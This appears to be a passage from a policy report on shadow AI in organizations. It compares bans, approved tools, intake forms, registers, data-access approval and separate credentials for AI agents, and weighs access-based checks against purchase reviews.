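Employers most often respond to shadow AI by banning it or by offering an approved tool, and the evidence that either works is weak. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. These operators have strict security obligations, yet only one reported having no unapproved AI, which it attributed to blocking all unapproved tools early on.

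That could be a real success, or staff could have switched to their phones, where the company wouldn't see them using AI. Several people at other operators said this was why they didn't block AI sites. They preferred use they could monitor and discuss. One operator's software for detecting data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. An operator that blocks AI sites would get fewer alerts whether its staff had stopped using AI or were using it elsewhere.

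Many of the operators had provided an approved tool, usually Copilot, and managers expected it to reduce unapproved use. They also reported that unapproved use continued, especially where the approved tool lacked a function or was hard to get. Some staff had formed the habit before their employer offered anything. These are managers' impressions. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure use before and after employers introduced a tool, so approved tools may have replaced much of the unapproved use without eliminating it.

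The case against bans has a similar weakness. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that prohibition barely changes risk, but it comes from a model whose results depend on its assumptions. The survey by Gillespie and colleagues can't show whether bans work either, because it didn't compare use before and after a ban. Nobody seems to have published a trial, and vendors' claims about their own products can't replace one.

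An employer that can't give everyone a licence at once could run such a trial without much difficulty. It could choose at random which departments get licences first, then compare the use of other AI sites in both groups before and after. Network logs would miss use on personal phones, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey. If logged use fell by 60% but the survey showed no change in unapproved use, the tool would mainly have moved that use to devices the logs don't cover.

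The Australian interviews also suggest how controls weaken. People often justified tolerating unapproved use on the grounds that it had caused no serious harm, which is how NASA's managers reasoned about the O-rings. Some operators had evidence that the risk was low, such as tight controls on their most sensitive systems. Others may have been unaware of any harm only because they could see little of the unapproved use.

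### Forms, registers and separate credentials

With a *single intake form*, staff request any AI tool the same way, whether or not it costs money. Some US cities already use one. The form works only if staff fill it in, and quick answers to low-risk requests give them a reason to.

A *register* lists the systems an organization knows about. It helps reviewers find a system again when a vendor changes it or its owner leaves. As the IRS inventory shows, a register can be years behind actual use, so it is better for recording other checks than for discovering AI.

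*Data-access approval* requires whoever is responsible for a set of records to agree before a new system connects to them. It was one of the main reasons so many departments reviewed Sepsis Watch, which Duke built itself. The person who approves access may know a lot about privacy but little about the AI's performance, so the approval has to trigger a separate evaluation of whether the AI works.

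*Separate credentials* give each agent its own account. Agents usually act through an employee's account, with that employee's privileges. When an agent has its own, an administrator can limit what it may read or change, see in the logs which actions it took, and switch it off without locking out the employee. Support for this control comes from how computer security works rather than from office trials, and standards for identifying agents are still incomplete.

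The table below compares these controls for a system that needs to read the organization's records. "Yes" means the control would normally catch the system if staff enforced it, and "sometimes" means the result depends on whether someone reports the system or on how the system works. The ratings are judgments about how the controls operate, because nobody has measured how well they work on all eight routes.

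| Route | Purchase review | Intake form | Register | Network blocks or logs | Data-access approval | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive purchase | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Purchase under a cost threshold | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Free trial, pilot or gift | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
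| Another body's contract | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded feature | No | No | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes |
| In-house development | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Employee's own tool | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Tool installed by an AI agent | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Embedded AI features are hard to catch because the software already has the data and an approved connection to the vendor. People at the Australian operators complained that vendors turned features on and mentioned AI in small print. The best check applies to updates, such as keeping new AI functions off until an administrator has reviewed them. Some operators switched off risky functions, including agents, but left the rest of the product available.

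### A meeting-notes agent on four routes

Suppose an office that decides benefit claims at a US federal agency starts using an agent that joins calls with claimants, summarizes each call, saves the summary to the case file and sends follow-up emails.

If the agency buys the agent through a tender, the purchasing memorandum applies. Before the agent handles any real calls, the agency tests it, involves its privacy officials, secures the right to monitor it and authorizes it to operate.

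A supervisor might instead buy the agent with a purchasing card. The memorandum covers contracts that follow a solicitation, and a small card purchase often has none, so the rules on testing and contract terms may not apply. The agent would still need an authorization to operate, but the security staff can enforce that only if they know the agent exists. They would probably find out when the supervisor asked for a connection to the case files.

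The agent could also arrive as an update to the office's video-call software. That software probably falls under the exemption for common commercial products, because it is widely available and has an obvious use besides AI. The agency has already authorized it, and it may already have access to calendars and recordings. Unless the contract requires a notice or an administrator has kept new features off, the agency may not learn of the agent until someone receives a summary from it.

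A caseworker can use an AI agent through a personal account without the agency buying anything. If the agent has to connect to the caseworker's work calendar, the agency can block the connection or require approval, but there is no connection to block if the caseworker records the call on a phone and pastes the summary into the case file. The AI transcriber that recorded an Ontario hospital's liver rounds was invited through a private calendar, so requiring approval for access to hospital calendars would not have stopped it. Requiring someone to admit each participant to the meeting might have stopped it.

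The use memorandum applies to the agent in the same way on all four routes. If the notes only help caseworkers remember a call, the use is probably not high-impact, and the agency can report it with its other meeting transcription. If a summary becomes a principal basis for refusing a claim, the use is high-impact, and the agency has to list it individually and apply all the safeguards unless an exemption covers it. The route does, however, affect how likely anyone is to carry out these duties.

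### The case for checking access instead of purchases

An organization can get an AI agent without buying anything, but the agent can't do much without access to the organization's systems. It needs that access to read records, send messages, change files or spend money, and the organization usually controls who gets it. A single check on access could therefore cover free trials, gifts, card purchases and in-house projects.

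The case for basing checks on an agent's access rather than its price gets stronger as agents do more. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents, which found that tools that change something, rather than only look something up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Checking access can also distinguish between risks better than checking price. Even a free agent needs a lot of review if it can cancel someone's benefits, but little if it can only read a public website.

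Access checks also allow oversight to continue after approval. If permissions expire after six months, someone has to decide whether the agent should keep them. A purchase is normally reviewed once and may not be reconsidered until the contract ends.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent often inherits its user's access. An employee who may read the sales database can start an agent that reads it too, and the agent's requests appear to come from an authorized person. Some people at the Australian operators described staff using approved tools on data they were allowed to see, but in ways nobody had assessed. One reported that an AI tool could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule, by combining information from different places. Giving agents separate credentials helps if the organization can make agents use them. It doesn't help much when an agent operates a browser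 where the employee is already logged in, because the agent's activity can look like the employee's own. Software that detects unregistered agents catches only some of them.

Access checks could also overwhelm the people who do them. With the invented figures from the start, reviewers see 95 of 100 systems that arrive by tender and 20 of 100 bought by card, and they evaluate 60% of what they see, or 69 systems. If access checks raise the number of card purchases they see from 20 to 70, reviewers will see 165 systems, but the same staff can still evaluate only 69, or 42%. If they take requests in the order they arrive, they will evaluate about 29 card purchases instead of 12, but only 40 tenders instead of 57. The checks help if reviewers instead use the fuller list to choose the 69 most dangerous systems.

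With agents, the number of requests can grow much faster than that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If an agent needs approval for every file, its reviewer will soon behave like the users who approve nearly every permission prompt. Organizations would do better to approve a limited set of permissions once, let software enforce the limits, and ask a person only when an agent needs more.

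Strict checks may also drive people to use AI in secret. Managers at several Australian operators believed this, and it is plausible, since an employee who has to wait two months for access can paste the same data into an AI tool on a phone in minutes. The size of the effect is unknown. The possibility is a good reason to decide quickly on low-risk requests and offer a usable alternative, but it does little to justify leaving sensitive records open to any agent.

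Some harmful uses of AI need no access to an organization's systems. The law school intern whose research put invented quotations into a federal ruling did not have to connect ChatGPT to the court's systems. When people bring an AI system's mistakes into their work themselves, only a review of the work will catch them, as it would catch mistakes from any other source.

An organization's control over access also ends at its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organization governs entirely from those that interact with other organizations' agents, either under shared rules or on the open internet. A company can decide what its purchasing agent may spend, but it can't inspect or switch off the sales agent of the supplier it is negotiating with. It has to depend on the supplier's own checks or on rules that both companies have accepted.
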